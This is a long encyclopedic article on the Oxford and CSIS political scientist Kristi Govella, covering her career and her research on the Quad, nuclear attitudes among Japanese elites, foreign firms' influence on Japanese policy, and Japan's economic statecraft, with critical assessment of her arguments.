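# Kristi Govella's career and her work on Japan, economic security and technology

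## Education and posts, from Berkeley to Oxford and Washington

Kristi Govella is a political scientist who studies Japan and the Indo-Pacific. She is an associate professor at the University of Oxford and also holds the Japan Chair at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington. Most of her work is about how economics, security and governance affect one another, and it relies on three terms. Economic security means protecting a country from harm that reaches it through trade, investment, supply chains or technology. Economic statecraft means using economic tools for non-economic ends, as when a government blocks a neighbour's exports to punish it for a military decision. Technology governance means the rules, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use a technology.

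Govella began learning Japanese in high school and came to political science only at university. In the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies' *Interview with Professor Kristi Govella*, she says a class on Japanese politics in her second year made her want to be a professor of the subject. She took her BA in political science and Japanese at the University of Washington in Seattle in 2005, then an MA (2007) and a PhD (2016) in political science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the University of Hawaii at Manoa. Her dissertation was on foreign firms in Japanese politics. Before finishing it, she published a 2007 article on Japanese politics with the Berkeley political scientist Steven Vogel and co-edited two volumes with Vinod Aggarwal, also of Berkeley, one on Russian foreign policy and Western responses to it and the other on links between trade and security. She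 has also lived in Japan for five years and held visiting fellowships at the University of Tokyo and Waseda University.

From 2016 to 2017 she was associate professor at the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, an institute of the US Department of Defense. There, as CSIS (2025) recounted when it appointed her, she taught courses on security to military and civilian representatives of the United States and Indo-Pacific countries, and briefed American officials on the region. A year of research followed, as a postdoctoral fellow in Harvard University's Program on U.S.-Japan Relations. In 2018 she became assistant professor of Asian studies at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa. (The titles seem to run backwards, from associate professor to postdoctoral fellow to assistant professor, but the first was at a government institute and the other two were at universities.)

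She stayed on the Hawaiʻi faculty until 2024. She taught courses on contested issues in contemporary Japan, capitalism in Asia and the region's international relations. She was also the first director of the university's Center for Indo-Pacific Affairs, which Congress funded.

### The German Marshall Fund, 2021 to 2022

Midway through her Hawaiʻi years, Govella took a post in Washington at the German Marshall Fund of the United States, an American policy organisation with a long-standing interest in US-European relations. She was a senior fellow there and the deputy director of its Asia Program, and she led the programme's work on Japan and Korea. The programme's director, Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist who had joined from CSIS in 2021, became one of Govella's co-authors. The fund has since renamed the programme the *Indo-Pacific Program*.

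CSIS lists two overlapping posts, an assistant professorship in Hawaiʻi held without a break from 2018 to 2024 and a position at the fund's Washington headquarters from 2021 to 2022. Neither CSIS nor either of her universities explains how she combined them. She may have taken a leave of absence, which would be the usual arrangement. She was working in Hawaiʻi after she left the fund, since the University of Hawaii at Manoa lists the fund among her former posts and the Center for Indo-Pacific Affairs as her current one.

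Her main subject at the fund was the Quad, the diplomatic grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. The four countries first worked together on relief after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Their officials held one exploratory meeting in 2007, but the project then lapsed for about a decade. In *The Future of the Quad and the Emerging Architecture in the Indo-Pacific*, Mohan and Govella (2022) attribute the lapse largely to Chinese criticism, the four governments' differing levels of concern about it, and domestic politics in each country. Officials revived the meetings in 2017, after all four governments had grown more anxious about China. In 2021 the Biden administration raised the meetings to the level of heads of government, and by that September the Quad had six working groups, covering vaccines, climate, critical and emerging technology, infrastructure, cybersecurity and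 space.

Govella and her colleague Garima Mohan concluded that the Quad would probably last this time, in much the same loose form. They drew on official statements, recent publications and interviews with policymakers and experts in the four countries. They found little interest in a secretariat or charter, since all four governments regarded flexibility as an asset, and little interest in new members, because the four wanted to strengthen the ties among themselves first. They expected the Quad to last mainly because its six working groups had brought in agencies with no part in defence policy, giving more officials in each capital a hand in its work. It also had support across the political spectrum in all four countries.

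That argument explains fairly well why a grouping survives, but less well why it would achieve anything. Mohan and Govella recognise this gap. They write that long-term survival depends on real benefits to the region, and that loose organisation and uneven bureaucratic capacity are obstacles to producing them. Vaccines were the obvious test of whether the Quad could do so. It had set out to produce and deliver a billion doses in the Indo-Pacific by the end of 2022. When the paper came out in June of that year, the four countries had provided 257 million.

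The four countries' work on technology had been groundwork. Their technology group had mapped strengths and weaknesses in semiconductor supply, issued common principles for technology supply chains, and signed a memorandum on widening the choice of 5G suppliers, partly through Open RAN, which lets operators build a mobile network from different makers' parts. They had divided up the work on cybersecurity, with Australia leading on protecting infrastructure, India on supply chains, Japan on training a workforce and the United States on standards for secure software. The space group worked mainly on exchanging satellite data to track climate change and respond to disasters.

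A second paper from the same month as the first, *Expanding Engagement among South Korea and the Quad Countries in the Indo-Pacific* (Govella, Mohan and Glaser, 2022), argues against starting with the usual question of whether South Korea should join the Quad. The members were not considering enlargement, and South Korea could have much of the benefit without joining. South Korea had kept its distance from the group because it depended on the United States for defence and on China for trade. China had been its largest trading partner since 2003 and accounted for a quarter of its exports and imports in 2020. China had already retaliated with economic pressure after Seoul decided in 2016 to host THAAD, an American anti-missile system.

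They set out the alternatives along two scales, depth and breadth. Depth ranges from consultation (exchanging information) to coordination (making national policies fit together without duplication) to cooperation (acting jointly). On breadth, South Korea could deal with one Quad member at a time, with two or three of them, with the whole group on a single issue, or with the whole group on broad strategy, in a format that diplomats call "Quad Plus". Seoul could choose a different combination for each problem, and for some purposes consultation is enough.

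Their recommendations cover eight areas, matched to the Quad's own working groups and activities. Those on technology are the most specific:

- South Korea and the four should develop and deploy open 5G and 6G networks together across the region.
- Seoul should use its 2021 memorandum with Australia on critical minerals, the raw materials of batteries and electronics, as a template for agreements with India, Japan and the United States.
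- It should build on its existing semiconductor dialogue with Washington to bring in other Quad members or the working groups.
- The five countries should write shared rules and norms for digital governance, to deal with problems that arise where technology and national security meet.

For cybersecurity, they propose joint training and support for other countries in the region, and help applying the United Nations' voluntary framework for state behaviour in cyberspace. For space, they propose sharing satellite data and tracking objects in orbit. The recommendations in the paper's summary do not include artificial intelligence. Proposals outside technology include linking vaccine partnerships and adding the port of Busan to a low-carbon shipping network.

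The scheme neatly avoids the membership question but is less convincing on China. Govella and colleagues argue that the Quad's turn to non-military work had removed the barrier to South Korean engagement. But Mohan and Govella, writing in the same month, say that traditional security cooperation is still a key element of the Quad, and one of the recommendations to Seoul is to consider taking part in the Malabar naval exercise, if only as an observer. China had punished South Korea over an anti-missile system, so Seoul had some reason to doubt that the barrier was gone. The timing also depended heavily on one politician, President Yoon Suk-yeol, so the opening could close at the next election. His predecessor, Moon Jae-in, had resisted siding openly with Washington against Beijing until late in his term, when he moved closer to the Quad's working groups. Yoon had just taken office promising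 much more.

In the same year, Govella and Glaser published an article in *Foreign Affairs* on mending relations between Japan and South Korea, and Govella wrote a paper on American supply-chain strategy for an Italian institute. She also edited two collections for the fund, one on climate cooperation between the Quad and South Korea and the other on governing the seas, outer space and cyberspace.

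### Oxford and the Japan Chair

Govella moved to Oxford in October 2024, the start date given in the Nissan Institute of Japanese Studies' announcement of her appointment. She belongs to the institute and the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies, and is a fellow of St Antony's College. According to the school's *Professor Kristi Govella*, she is course director of both master's degrees in Japanese Studies, the MSc and the MPhil. In autumn 2025 she was due to teach a graduate option on Japan's domestic politics and foreign relations since the end of the Second World War. In her first year at Oxford she finished projects on undersea cables, the governance of outer space, Japanese economic statecraft, and cooperation between the United States, Japan and South Korea. In her second she planned to compare countries' economic security policies, study the political strategies of foreign companies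 in Japan, and work again on the Quad.

CSIS announced on 31 March 2025 that Govella would become senior adviser and Japan Chair while keeping her Oxford post. Japan Chair is also the name of a research programme, which CSIS's *Japan Chair* describes as a venue in Washington for studying relations between the United States and Japan. CSIS set her an agenda that included military alliances, economic security, critical and emerging technologies, and the governance of the maritime, space and cyber domains. Many of the programme's publications are by other people. In August 2026, for example, Deirdre Martin wrote about Japan's new intelligence bureau and Ryosuke Inoue wrote about food security.

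Govella's work since then has focused more on diplomacy and defence. According to CSIS, in 2026 she recorded podcasts on Japan's policy in Southeast Asia and on tension between Japan and China, spoke to Bloomberg about the Japanese prime minister's visit to India, and commented in *The Japan Times* on how Chinese restrictions on minerals were testing Japan's military build-up. She also co-edits the journal *Asia Policy*.

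### What Japanese elites think about nuclear weapons

In her largest recent project, Govella and Victor Cha, who holds the Korea Chair at CSIS, surveyed "strategic elites" in Japan and South Korea on whether their countries should acquire nuclear weapons. Neither country has any, and both rely on extended deterrence, the United States' promise to defend its allies with all its forces, including nuclear ones. The respondents were current and former officials, members of parliament, academics, think-tank experts and company executives. The survey closed at the end of October 2025, and Cha and Govella presented the results in Washington on 18 June 2026.

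Nearly 80 per cent of the Japanese respondents and 75 per cent of the South Koreans either opposed their own country acquiring nuclear weapons or were unsure about it, according to The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026), a reprint of a *South China Morning Post* report. The article does not give the number of respondents, so readers cannot judge how much of the difference between the two countries is due to chance. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, her report on the Japanese half of the survey, describes a majority of Japanese elites as against acquisition, which would put the opponents alone somewhere between half and four fifths of the Japanese respondents.

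A 2024 Gallup poll found that over 72 per cent of the South Korean public favoured a national nuclear arsenal, almost the reverse of the elite view. Japan has no such split. Govella pointed to polls in which around 80 per cent of the Japanese public do not support acquisition, and said that press reports had exaggerated the momentum for nuclear weapons among Japanese decision-makers. The minorities in favour had different reasons. South Korean supporters mainly wanted a means of dealing with North Korea, while Japanese supporters worried most about whether the American commitment would last.

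Govella reports that Japanese opinion could still shift if South Korea acquired the bomb or the United States reduced its military presence. At the June event, CSIS experts suggested that a neighbour's bomb might matter more than a cut in American troops. Cha and Govella drew the policy conclusion in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "Why Japan and South Korea Won't Go Nuclear". According to the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies' *Professor Kristi Govella publishes new article*, they think the fear of imminent nuclear arming is often exaggerated, but they want Washington to recommit to extended deterrence in Asia so that neither ally takes the first step.

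Survey respondents can only predict how they would react to a South Korean bomb, and a real one would come with a crisis that no questionnaire can reproduce. If their predictions are roughly right, Japan's nuclear restraint depends partly on decisions in Seoul. Most South Korean voters already favour nuclear weapons, although most of the country's elite does not.

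## How foreign firms influence Japanese policy

In her doctoral research, *Permeable Policymaking*, Govella (2016) asks how foreign firms gain a say in policy once a closed economy opens, and why they go about it so differently from one industry to another. Japan kept foreign companies out for most of its modern history and then let them in rather quickly. The government granted only 101 new permits under its main foreign investment law in the whole of the 1950s. In 1999 and 2000, Japan took in more foreign direct investment than in the previous three decades combined.

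T.J. Pempel chaired her dissertation committee, and Thomas Gold and her co-authors Vogel and Aggarwal also sat on it. She did two years of fieldwork in Japan, using archives, market data, newspapers and direct observation, and interviewing company lobbyists, trade associations and former American trade officials. She then compared four sectors from the end of the Second World War to 2016: agriculture, pharmaceuticals, insurance, and information and communications technology.

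### From home governments to coalitions

A foreign firm facing a closed market can do little except ask its own government to press for access. American companies did this for decades, and the US government pressed Japan hard through sector-by-sector talks in the 1980s and threats of retaliation. Large Japanese manufacturers also sometimes lobbied for foreign companies whose technology they wanted, and after the economy stalled in the 1990s, the Japanese government itself came to want foreign investment.

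Once a foreign firm has a business in Japan, it can also join a Japanese trade association, find a well-connected Japanese partner, build ties with officials directly or team up with a patients' group. Govella calls these insider strategies, as opposed to outsider strategies such as lobbying at home or working through a foreign chamber of commerce.

Govella argues that how a foreign firm can influence policy depends on how its sector opened. A partial opening lets in only some firms and gives each of them something different to protect. A company with a profitable niche may fear further competition, while one waiting for slow regulators wants more reform. Foreign firms can take a side when Japanese producers disagree, but when those producers are united, foreign firms have nobody to join and turn to their home governments instead.

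Govella defines a cross-national coalition as domestic and foreign actors who knowingly coordinate strategy and pool resources to change policy. Such a coalition may last only for a single dispute. Around 1990, American chains and large Japanese retailers both wanted Japan to scrap a law restricting big stores, but she does not count them as a coalition because they did not coordinate.

Her four sectors give four patterns:

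| Sector | How it opened | Who opposed whom | Resulting politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Hardly at all | Foreign producers against Japanese producers | Classic trade politics |
| Pharmaceuticals | Competitive firms, foreign and Japanese, pulled away from small Japanese ones | A cross-national coalition against small Japanese firms | Gradual globalisation |
| Insurance | A few foreign firms with political backing entered one niche | Foreign incumbents against a possible cross-national coalition | Selective deregulation |
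| Information technology | Global firms set the main rules, with Japanese firms on the margins | One cross-national coalition against another | Regulatory competition |

### Rice, drugs and cancer insurance

In agriculture, the baseline case, American rice millers had almost no business in Japan and no organised allies there, so they petitioned the US trade representative and lost control of the issue as a result. Washington made rice part of the global trade talks then under way. In 1993 Japan agreed to end its ban on rice imports, but on terms that let its government manage the trade. According to a 2003 estimate, less than 0.5 per cent of the American rice that Japan imported reached consumers as identifiably American. Two decades after the ban ended, US negotiators let Japan keep a 778 per cent tariff on rice, partly to keep protecting American car makers.

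Large research-based drug companies of all nationalities had more in common with one another than with small Japanese firms that relied on older drugs. In 2009 the health ministry asked the whole industry for a single proposal on the next round of price cuts. PhRMA, the American drug makers' association, hired consultants to write a draft, and the Japanese association started its own. The Japanese association had more than 60 small members and only about ten large, innovative ones, but the large ones preferred the American version and made a deal with the foreign firms. The resulting plan spared innovative drugs from cuts until their patents expired. Average prices still fell by 5.2 per cent in 2010, about as much as in other years, so the coalition mainly changed which companies bore the cuts.

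Foreign drug companies also campaigned with Japanese partners and patient groups for faster approvals, and the regulator that Japan established in 2004 grew from 256 staff to 605 by 2010. The American Chamber of Commerce in Japan estimated that the government had acted on 37 per cent of the recommendations in the chamber's 2011 health paper. The chamber was assessing its own lobbying, and the government may have planned some of those changes anyway.

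Insurance is the most surprising case, because the leading foreign firms fought deregulation. Two American companies, Aflac and AIG, dominated a niche that included cancer, hospital and accident policies. By 1991 Aflac had 90 per cent of the Japanese market in cancer insurance and did three quarters of its business in Japan. When the finance ministry planned to let the big Japanese insurers into the niche, the two companies lobbied Washington, and agreements between the two governments in 1994 and 1996 kept most of that competition out until 2001. American officials argued that Japan should open its main insurance markets first, so that foreign firms would not lose their niche before they could compete elsewhere. Aflac later lobbied to keep the state-backed postal insurer out of cancer insurance too. In 2013 the postal insurer agreed to expand sales of Aflac's cancer policies to all 20,000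 post offices.

In her summary of the cases, Govella lists a cross-national coalition opposing the insurance incumbents, but she writes elsewhere that no such coalition formed. Smaller foreign insurers and Japanese companies had reason to join forces against Aflac and AIG but never did. So only two of the four sectors have working coalitions of the kind she describes.

### Copyright in the Trans-Pacific Partnership

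The chapter on information technology is early work by Govella on the politics of technology rules. Japanese technology companies had succeeded at home with products and standards that hardly anyone else used. In 1993, for instance, the telephone company NTT chose a digital mobile standard that only Japan adopted, while 120 countries had adopted the European-led alternative by the end of 1998. Japanese firms therefore had little part in writing global rules, while American firms had a large one. The American firms disagreed with one another, and each side sought Japanese allies.

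One of these disputes was about how long copyright should last. Japanese law protected a work for the author's life plus 50 years, and American law for life plus 70. JASRAC, the Japanese society for the rights of authors, composers and publishers, had long asked for the longer term, but the government had refused, arguing that it would not benefit Japanese producers. In 2013 Japan joined the negotiations for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. The United States was demanding life plus 70 in those negotiations.

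Hollywood studios, record companies and software makers such as Microsoft and Oracle wanted strong copyright protection. So did JASRAC and the Japanese associations of record companies, film producers and writers. Google and other internet companies wanted looser rules, especially an American-style "fair use" exception, which permits some reuse of protected work without permission. Japanese supporters of looser rules included digital-rights groups, the online library Aozora Bunko and the amateur artists who sell *doujinshi*, comics that use other people's characters. About 35,000 creators sell their work at Comiket, a Tokyo fair that drew 590,000 people in 2013.

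The artists worried especially about a clause that let the authorities prosecute without a complaint from the copyright holder. Without a fair use exception, they could face criminal charges over fan comics that the original author did not mind. In March 2015 digital-rights groups presented a statement, backed by 63 organisations and businesses, against the copyright provisions. Later, 110 groups and 3,637 individuals signed a petition to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

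The content industry won in the text that negotiators completed in October 2015, which set the copyright term at the author's life plus 70 years and obliged countries to ban tools for breaking digital locks. Google's side got a general provision on balancing copyright with exceptions to it, which was new in a trade agreement, but countries could choose not to enact the exceptions for education, criticism and news reporting. That was enough for Google to endorse the agreement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group that had opposed the same provisions, called the longer term a transfer of wealth from users to corporations. The Japanese government promised to spare fan works that did not hurt the copyright holder's profits, though the agreement contained no such promise. Govella finished writing in August 2016, when ratification was still pending in both countries,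 so she assesses the treaty's text and not Japanese law.

It is less clear that coalitions decided the matter. JASRAC had lobbied at home for years without success, and it succeeded only once the American government took up the demand in a trade negotiation, roughly as the rice millers had. Govella shows that Hollywood and its Japanese counterparts lobbied for the same thing at the same time, but she gives little evidence that they planned it together or shared resources, which is the test she had used to rule out the retailers.

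### The revision of Japan's privacy law

The privacy dispute is better evidence for her argument. In 2003 Japan passed its first comprehensive privacy law, under European influence and after a public scare over a plan to link government databases to a national identity number. The law barred companies from passing personal data to third parties without consent. Large Japanese firms did not resist, because they already had to follow European rules when they traded with Europe and had little need to buy and sell data.

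American technology companies were making little progress against European regulators, and their representatives in Japan told Govella in interviews that they saw the country as a potential counterweight. In 2009 the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan published more than 70 recommendations on the internet economy. The next year the American and Japanese governments began an annual dialogue in which Microsoft, Google and Intel took part alongside Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC. The Japanese companies gradually came to share the American companies' position, because they expected analysing large data sets to be their next source of profit. In a 2014 survey, however, only about 8 per cent of Japanese companies used big data.

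When the government began revising the law in 2014, the chamber asked it to let companies share anonymized data and to end overlapping authority among ministries. A Japanese business association led by Hiroshi Mikitani, the head of the online retailer Rakuten, argued that privacy rules should not hinder innovation. Officials changed their proposal to let industry write its own rules, which an outside body would review. The Diet passed the revision in September 2015. According to Govella, it followed many of the chamber's recommendations, let companies use personal information for new purposes without asking for consent again, and created a single supervisory body.

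So the business side prevailed over the academics and security companies who had warned about privacy. But the Abe government and the economy ministry wanted a data industry for their own reasons, and might have loosened the law without Google's help. The single supervisor was not purely an American victory either, since the European model already included independent regulators. The second coalition that the theory requires is also hard to find. European officials and Japanese academics both favoured stricter rules, but Govella does not show them working together.

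### Four sectors and a rival explanation

Govella chose her four sectors because their coalitions differed. This is a sensible way to find a mechanism, and studying one country holds institutions and culture roughly constant. But the design can't show how reliably the mechanism works. Each sector opened in a different way and had a different outcome, so any other difference between sectors such as rice and cancer insurance might explain the results just as well. She also stresses that the early opening only creates opportunities that firms may or may not take, which is realistic but makes the theory hard to refute.

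Her short accounts of five more sectors give her argument a little more support. Coca-Cola entered Japan early, allied with the brewer Kirin and with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to win concessions from the government, and then kept Pepsi far behind, much as Aflac held off its rivals. The car industry fits her argument less well. Foreign carmakers formed partnerships, such as Renault's with Nissan, but could not use their partners' political connections to remove the remaining barriers and continued to rely on their home governments.

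Govella argues that if foreign firms can influence policy even in Japan, an extreme case of protectionism among rich countries, they should have more influence in open ones. She may be right, but Japan also depended on the United States for its defence, and American pressure did much to open all four sectors. A country that could safely ignore that pressure might have opened differently, or much later.

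Six years earlier Kenji Kushida, another Berkeley student, whom Vogel advised, had explained the behaviour of foreign firms in Japan differently. His dissertation, *Inside the Castle Gates*, distinguishes firms that worked within established organisations and habits of policymaking from firms that openly challenged them. He attributes the difference to "clock speed", the rate at which a company changes such things as its products, processes and organisation. Fast firms tend to challenge the established order, and slow ones tend to work within it. His cases come from banking and securities, insurance, telecommunications and pharmaceuticals, so the two dissertations cover many of the same industries.

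Kushida and Govella mostly answer different questions. Kushida explains how foreign firms lobby, and Govella explains whom they side with and what they ask for. A slow-moving firm could work quietly inside the system for either more or less competition. Govella's account is stronger on insurance, because Kushida's concept of clock speed, if it varies mainly between sectors, cannot easily explain why Aflac and the smaller foreign insurers wanted opposite things. Her account is weaker on copyright, because Hollywood and Google were already in dispute in America and would probably have brought that dispute to Japan however the Japanese technology market had opened.

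Govella kept working on the subject and lectured on it as a candidate for her post at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa. The abstract in the university's *Job Talk* announcement puts more weight on the "sometimes unexpected" consequences of how a sector opened. By October 2017 she had a new subtitle, "Foreign Firms, Cross-National Coalitions, and Varieties of Sectoral Liberalization in Japan", which appears in the Harvard Program on U.S.-Japan Relations' *Permeable Policymaking* (2017). She is now writing a book on multinational firms. Little beyond its subject is public, but if it grows out of the dissertation, it will have to cover what happened to the trade agreement and the privacy law after August 2016.

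## How trade policy serves security aims

Governments wanted the Trans-Pacific Partnership partly for security reasons, and Govella had begun studying such reasons before she finished her dissertation. *Linking Trade and Security* (Aggarwal and Govella, 2013) collects case studies of the World Trade Organization (WTO), Asia's regional groupings, and the bilateral trade agreements of Asian countries, the United States and the European Union.

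The book is about trade-security linkages, the connections that governments or institutions make between trade arrangements and security aims. Singapore's 2003 trade agreement with the United States is a clear example. Singapore's government cared most about security and expected little economic gain, because the country's economy was small and already open.

Earlier scholars had mostly asked whether countries that trade more fight less. Many found that they do and some found no effect, depending partly on how the scholars measured trade and conflict. Aggarwal and Govella studied trade agreements rather than trade flows, asking why governments sign them and how the agreements affect security. They warned that answers to the second question were speculative because so many of the agreements were new.

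They also defined security broadly. Traditional security is the military defence of a state's territory and interests. Non-traditional security protects the state from dangers such as terrorism, piracy and cyberattacks. Human security protects individuals from hunger, disease and repression. A policy can improve one kind of security while harming another. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, then made up of China, Russia and four Central Asian states, seems to have made Central Asia more stable, but Ming Wan argues in the book that it also helped its members suppress dissent at home.

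### Real connections and bargaining tactics

The book's classification of linkages comes from Aggarwal's earlier work. It depends on whether two issues are connected and whether the government under pressure believes they are.

| Type of linkage | Are the issues connected? | What the target government believes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Yes | They are connected | Stable cooperation |
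| Failed substantive | Yes | They are not, but it gives way to power | A temporary solution |
| Tactical | No | They are not, but it gives way to power | An unstable arrangement |
| Failed tactical | No | They are connected, by mistake | Cooperation until it notices the mistake |

"Failed" here means that the attempt did not make the target see the connection as it is. The word is confusing because the target may well sign the agreement anyway.

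Two cases from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific economies, show the difference. Japan persuaded the other members from the start that energy supply belonged on an economic agenda. Many members imported most of their energy and others exported it, so the subject mattered to both groups and remained part of APEC's work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States added counterterrorism, arguing that terrorism threatened growth. The other members accepted this but increasingly saw the argument as a tactic, and by 2008 the subject had disappeared from the agenda. Aggarwal and Govella count this as a tactical linkage. It might have begun as the fourth type, since some members apparently found the American argument persuasive at first.

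The scheme is hard to apply because it depends on knowing why countries agreed to a linkage. Aggarwal and Govella concede that they can't easily tell whether countries accepted American and European demands out of conviction or weakness, yet this is supposed to determine whether a linkage will last. Someone also has to decide whether the issues are connected before classifying a linkage, and that can be disputed. Experts in rich countries may think that trade and labour standards belong together, while developing countries see disguised protectionism.

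### Asia, Europe and the United States

Traditional security concerns did much more to bring about trade agreements than human security concerns did. During the Cold War, the United States treated the world trading system as part of its alliance against communism. It helped Japan join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, over European objections, and presidents used the communist threat to resist American industries that wanted protection. Later, the United States signed trade agreements with Israel and Jordan largely for strategic reasons, and after 2001 it pursued agreements with supporters of the Iraq war such as Australia, Bahrain and Oman.

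American and European negotiators also asked for commitments that had little to do with armies. The agreement with Jordan, signed in 2000, was the first American one to put labour and environmental standards in its main text. The European Union went further, adding clauses on human rights, weapons of mass destruction and small arms to its agreements. It had used its power to suspend benefits in more than twenty cases since 1995, all involving African, Caribbean and Pacific countries that needed access to its market. India, which needed that access less, refused to accept the clauses. The European record therefore reflects bargaining power at least as much as persuasion.

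Asian governments mostly kept labour, human rights and the environment out of their trade agreements with one another. Japan's agreement with the Philippines was a rare exception. Japan agreed to admit 400 nurses and 600 caregivers, over the objections of its nursing associations, but then required qualifying examinations that few of them could pass. According to Atsushi Yamada's chapter, the arrangement did not satisfy either government or the workers.

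In *Linking trade and security* (2014), his review of the book for *World Trade Review*, the legal scholar Henry Gao points to much older links between the two. The Han dynasty opened the Silk Road in search of allies against the Huns, and in the nineteenth century states used gunboats to protect trade. Aggarwal and Govella study what trade agreements do for security and largely leave aside the use of force to support trade.

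### Japan as a user of economic tools

*The Adaptation of Japanese Economic Statecraft* (Govella 2021) applied these ideas to a single country and extended them from trade to development aid and technology. In the earlier book's Cold War chapters, Japan mostly benefits from links that another country made between trade and security, while in the 2021 paper Japan makes such links itself.

Govella argues that Japan has used the same economic tools since the Second World War, but for changing purposes. It first used them to rejoin international society after its defeat. It then used them to pursue "comprehensive security", a Japanese idea that put supplies of energy and raw materials alongside military defence, and later human security. Traditional security was the next aim, and competition between the United States and China has made it more pressing. She describes Japan's recent policy as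 hedging, which means cooperating with a powerful country while preparing in case it becomes a threat. Japan tries to keep the international order stable and counters China only in selected areas.

### Saving the Trans-Pacific Partnership

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016. It could take effect only if countries with 85 per cent of the members' combined output ratified it, and the United States had about 60 per cent. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, days after Japan had completed its ratification, so the agreement could no longer take effect as written.

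Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said in November 2016 that the agreement would be meaningless without the United States, but within months his government was leading the effort to save it. Japan hosted negotiators from the eleven remaining countries at Hakone in July 2017, and ministers settled the main terms in Vietnam that November. They dropped the 85 per cent rule, so that any six ratifications would bring the agreement into force. They kept nearly all the old text but suspended 22 provisions, many of them American demands, which they could restore if the United States rejoined. The new agreement took effect on 30 December 2018.

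The suspended provisions included the longer copyright term that Hollywood and JASRAC had won. Japan adopted the longer term anyway on the day the agreement took effect, and had also accepted it in a trade agreement with the European Union.

Govella reads Japan's trade policy in these years as an attempt to support multilateral agreements at an unpredictable time, and to use them both to engage China and to counter it. Commercial gain alone does not explain Japan's rescue of the Trans-Pacific Partnership very well, because Japan had lost the prospect of better access to the American market and already had trade agreements with eight of the other ten members. Japan's preference for this kind of grouping also predates Trump. The 2013 book observed that China wanted Asian regionalism to develop in a forum it could dominate, while Japan wanted to include countries such as Australia, India and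 the United States.

But Japan's support for the eleven-country trade agreement has a good explanation that doesn't involve China, which is that it helped protect Japan's beef farmers from American demands. Abe's government had already suffered politically for its concessions on farm imports, and it expected Washington to ask for more in bilateral talks. The agreement let Japan refuse to offer the United States more on agriculture than it had given the other members, and the limited deal the two countries made in 2019 broadly stayed within those terms.

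Hedging is also a broad concept that can explain trade agreements both with and without China. In November 2020 Japan signed the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a looser agreement that includes China. This counts as engagement, while an agreement that excludes China counts as countering it. The concept would be easier to test if its definition included something a hedging government would refuse to do.

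### Patrol boats and satellites

Strategic intent is easier to see in aid. Govella finds that Japan has used it to stabilise Asian countries under pressure from China and strengthen their ability to defend themselves. Japan lent the Philippines the money for ten coastguard ships and gave patrol vessels to Vietnam while both countries were in dispute with China over the South China Sea. Need alone can hardly explain Japan's choice of equipment and recipients, although coastguards also catch smugglers and rescue sailors. In 2015 Japan also changed its aid charter to allow aid to foreign armed forces for non-military purposes such as disaster relief. In 2023 it set up a separate programme to give equipment to friendly armed forces, which makes the strategic purpose of the earlier aid look clearer still.

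The technology case concerns outer space, where almost everything is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. In 1969 the Diet resolved that Japan would use space only for peaceful purposes, and governments took that to exclude even defensive military uses. They then loosened the rule gradually. In 1985 the government let the Self-Defense Forces use satellites of types already common in civilian life. After North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, the government decided to build its own reconnaissance satellites. It called them "information-gathering satellites", made disaster monitoring their second purpose and put the Cabinet in charge of them. The first two went into orbit in 2003.

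China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in January 2007, showing that it could destroy other countries' satellites. The next year Japan passed a Basic Space Law that permitted defensive military uses, and in 2012 the Diet amended the law governing the civilian space agency to match. Japan also built a system of positioning satellites, with four in service from 2018. They make GPS more accurate in cities, where tall buildings block signals, and could help the armed forces if an enemy interfered with GPS. Equipment for tracking debris can also track other countries' satellites. In 2020 the Air Self-Defense Force created its first space unit to monitor activity in orbit.

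Govella concludes that Japan has increasingly militarised its dual-use technology to improve its ability to respond to Chinese activity in space. The record clearly supports the militarisation, but China's role is less certain, at least in the early stages, because North Korea prompted the reconnaissance satellites. Industry also had its own motives. Under a 1990 agreement with Washington, Japan opened its government purchases of non-research satellites to foreign bidders. Japanese manufacturers lost much of that business to American ones, and defence contracts were an obvious replacement. China better explains the later work on monitoring and protecting satellites.

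It is also unclear whether Japan's satellites count as economic statecraft. A trade agreement or an aid loan is plainly an economic tool, but a satellite that a government orders for its own security looks more like defence procurement. If that counts, so does much ordinary military spending. The label fits the positioning satellites fairly well, because Japan could use a civilian system for defence, but it fits the reconnaissance satellites badly, because they had a security purpose from the beginning.

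### What the choice of cases leaves out

Govella chose to study tools that the government controls directly. Officials sign treaties, approve loans and order satellites, so a change in any of these at least reflects a decision by the state. A fall in Japanese investment in China might only reflect rising wages there. This choice leaves private companies almost entirely out of the analysis, although they own most of the factories and supply chains that make a country vulnerable.

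Governments also have less control over trade policy than they appear to. Govella treats the Trans-Pacific Partnership here as a tool of the state, while in her dissertation lobbyists fight over the same agreement. Both accounts can be true, since a government may want an agreement for strategic reasons and leave much of the detail to lobbyists. But anyone who infers the government's strategy from the finished policy will probably overestimate how much of the policy was strategic.

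Govella calls Japan an "extreme case", a research-design term for a case where the thing under study is unusually strong or weak. Japan's constitution restricts its use of force, so it has had more reason than most rich countries to pursue security by economic means. That makes the practice easy to observe and lets her follow it across seven decades. The case doesn't show how often countries with fewer military restrictions do the same.

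### From promotion to protection

Charles Lichfield of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sees a sharper break in *How Japanese economic statecraft has shifted from promotion to protection* (2025), which draws on three months of interviews with Japanese policymakers in Washington and Tokyo. He writes that Japan treated security and economics separately until the later years of Abe's second term, which ran from 2012 to 2020. China had given Japan a reason to reconsider in 2010 by withholding critical minerals for several months.

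In 2019 Japan's National Security Secretariat created an economic security team, which has only ten people but can convene the major ministries. In 2020 the government lowered the stake at which foreign investors in sensitive industries must give advance notice, from 10 per cent of a company to 1 per cent. After the pandemic exposed weaknesses in supply chains, the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 created a minister for economic security.

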